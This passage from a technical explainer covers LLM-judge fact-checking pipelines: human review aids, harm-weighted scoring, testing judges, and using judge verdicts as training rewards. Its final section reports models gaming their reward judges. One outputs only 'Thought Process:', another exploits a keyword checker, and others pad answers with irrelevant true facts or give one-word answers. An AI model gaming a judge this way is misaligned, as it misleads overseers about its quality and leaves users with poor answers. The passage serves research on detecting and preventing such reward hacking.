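Seeing the evidence no longer helped once the raters had gained experience. In a later round, unaided individual raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Showing raters everything, including the judge's confidence, made them less accurate. A developer therefore has to keep testing the reviewers as well as the judge. These raters handled between 13 and 25 sentences an hour, so the worked example's five minutes per flag is a slightly cautious estimate.

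*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes another way to limit the judge's influence. To correct a dataset of database queries, an expert investigated each item before reading the AI reviewer's report. Another person then checked the correction and looked for errors the expert had missed. The study didn't compare this order with the reverse, and the procedure takes more human time than approving or rejecting the AI reviewer's flags.

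A judge should also be able to abstain by returning "can't tell" instead of a forced verdict. Abstaining helps only if it leads to a further step, such as another search or a human check. Developers should report the judge's abstention rate along with its error rates, because a judge that answers only the easy cases can look very accurate.

### Giving dangerous errors more weight

The cost of a false acceptance varies from claim to claim, so a pipeline can use a lower cut-off for claims that could do more harm. *VetScore* applies a related idea to answers for vets. One call decides whether the cited passages support each claim, and another rates from 1 to 5 how much harm the claim could do if it were wrong. The harm rating ignores whether the claim is actually true. The unsupported harm in a passage is:

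sum of w^2.426 over the unsupported claims

Here w is a claim's harm rating. The researchers chose the exponent so that a claim rated 5 counts as much as four claims rated 1, 2, 3 and 4 together. Suppose a passage has one unsupported claim about a drug dose, rated 5, and three supported claims, each rated 2. Three quarters of its claims are supported, but the dose claim accounts for about 75% of the total weight, so the passage scores about 25%.

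Veterinary experts rated the same claims, and the researchers calculated scores from those ratings in the same way. Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the experts' total for unsupported harm when they included harm ratings, and 0.67 when they didn't. When the score was a share of the passage's total harm, the harm ratings did not improve the correlation. Asking the model for one overall risk-adjusted score, without splitting the passage, gave a much lower correlation of 0.46.

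These correlations don't show that the weights are right, because the experts' scores used the same formula. The experts also agreed less about harm than about whether the sources supported a claim. Detailed instructions helped the models. When the researchers removed the description of each rating, the correlation for harm fell from 0.73 to 0.66.

Severity ratings work better for deciding what people should read first than for deciding what to discard. In Bianchi and colleagues' check of published papers, people considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes potentially serious, but the AI checker had marked only 62 of those as serious. A pipeline that showed people only the mistakes marked serious would have hidden the other 24. Neither system weights omissions, which need their own severity ratings, like those in the clinical fact lists.

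### Testing the pipeline, and testing it again

Before using the pipeline, a developer has to measure how often it misses errors and how often it raises false alarms on texts like the ones it will check. If a judge raises no false alarms on n control claims known to be correct, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such claims without a false alarm.

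Planted errors make recall easy to estimate, because the developer knows where they are. But they may be easier or harder to find than the errors an author model makes by itself. To measure recall on natural errors, people have to read claims that the judge passed, which is slow when errors are rare. In the one-stage example, only 8 of the 1,736 passed claims are false, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one false claim. It is more efficient to read many of the claims on which the judges disagreed and fewer of the others, then adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

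People should also check whether the flags are right. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two team members labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

When a new judge scores worse than the old one, the labels may be wrong. Qi and colleagues replaced a general question about job details with a series of smaller checks, and the judge's agreement with the human labels fell from 95.6% to 82.1%. They reviewed disagreements of this kind across their tests and found 67 outdated labels.

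The developer should repeat these tests after any change of model or prompt, since either can move the threshold without changing overall accuracy. The old and new judges should check the same labelled claims, so that people can read the verdicts that changed. Old scores also stop being comparable with new ones. *QUBRIC* (2026) lost its evaluation model during the study, when that model was retired. It used the successor for its additional experiments and re-scored every model in each comparison with it, including the starting point.

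A change in one stage can disrupt the next. A new claim extractor may produce longer claims than the judge handles well, and a more lenient open search passes fewer errors to the flag check. The developer therefore has to retest the whole pipeline as well as the part that changed.

### What happens when the verdicts train the author model

When a developer uses the judge's verdicts as training rewards, the judge's blind spots can spread to the author model, as discussed in the previous section.

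*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with automatic rewards, mostly in maths and programming, and concludes that the kind of mistake a checker makes matters more than how often it makes them. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, by an amount that depends on recall minus the false-alarm rate. For the judge in the worked example, that difference is 0.90 − 0.10, so about 80% of the training signal would remain. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still solved 72.0% of a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But another model failed to learn with 30% reversed.

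Mistakes that the author model can trigger are much more dangerous. One judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. After a model was trained against that judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In a controlled test, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced the model's real accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

Models can exploit a judge in subtler ways in factual writing. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards based on VeriScore. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

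| Reward | Supported claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share supported, plus detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, plus relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

When a model was rewarded for detail as well as accuracy, it got the highest factual scores but gave the least useful answers, because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A further reward, for answers that another judge preferred to the original model's, fixed most of this. With it, factual precision was only 1.6 points lower than when the share of supported claims was the only reward.

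Judging the whole answer may also make the reward harder to exploit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to maximize either the share of claims that VeriScore rated as supported or the score from a single check of the whole answer. The single check gave an answer one point if the judge found no contradiction with the retrieved documents, and zero otherwise.

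Training with VeriScore as the reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, and training with the whole-answer check cut it to 37.5%. However, the model's score on a test of general answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore, but only to 53.9 with the whole-answer check. The model trained on VeriScore wrote vaguer answers. With the whole-answer check, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

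The improvement seems to depend on both the pass-or-fail score and the whole-answer check. Turning VeriScore's percentage into a pass or fail still lowered quality, and the model learned to exploit a judge that rated whole answers from 0 to 10. A weakness of the whole-answer check is that it accepts any claim the documents don't mention. The model could also avoid contradictions by writing less, which it did when the training penalty for moving away from the original model was weak. A stronger penalty prevented this.

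*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar drift towards short, evasive answers and tests two remedies. The first rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. This did not help, possibly because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones. The second penalized answers that made fewer claims than the original model's. This led to longer answers, but with a higher risk of false claims.

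Gains from this kind of training may not carry over to other settings. Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods and found no substantial improvement in factual accuracy. The model trained with one of these methods, FAITH, had learned to give one-word answers. Its biographies averaged 0.6 claims, yet it had the highest share of supported claims, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model.

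The team also tested the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. Such claims were at least as common with the other methods that produced long answers, so this result doesn't show that the reward caused them. The test used only a tenth of the original amount of training, so it is weak evidence against the published gains.

Developers can try to fix the judge instead. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a judge to reject the meaningless answers that had fooled it. This prevented all eight of the training failures seen with the original judge, but a new search still found answers that fooled the improved judge 9–31% of the time. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) refined a judge's written criteria, which reduced the share of deliberately exploitative answers with high scores from 46.4% to 36.0%.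 Neither improved judge would be safe to train against for long without further checks.

The training score tends to rise whether the author model is improving or exploiting the judge, so it can't be used to tell the two apart. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore evaluated its results with two judges from other model families, which did not use the training criteria.

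The judge's error rates can also change as the author model improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. They recommend measuring both error rates on the author model's output at the start and end of training. A developer could also keep one framing, such as the omission pass, out of the reward and use it only for evaluation. If the reward rises while the text leaves out more critical facts, the author model has probably learned to score higher with the judge by including less information. None of these studies tested whether a held-out framing of the same judge would detect this as reliably as a different model or a person.
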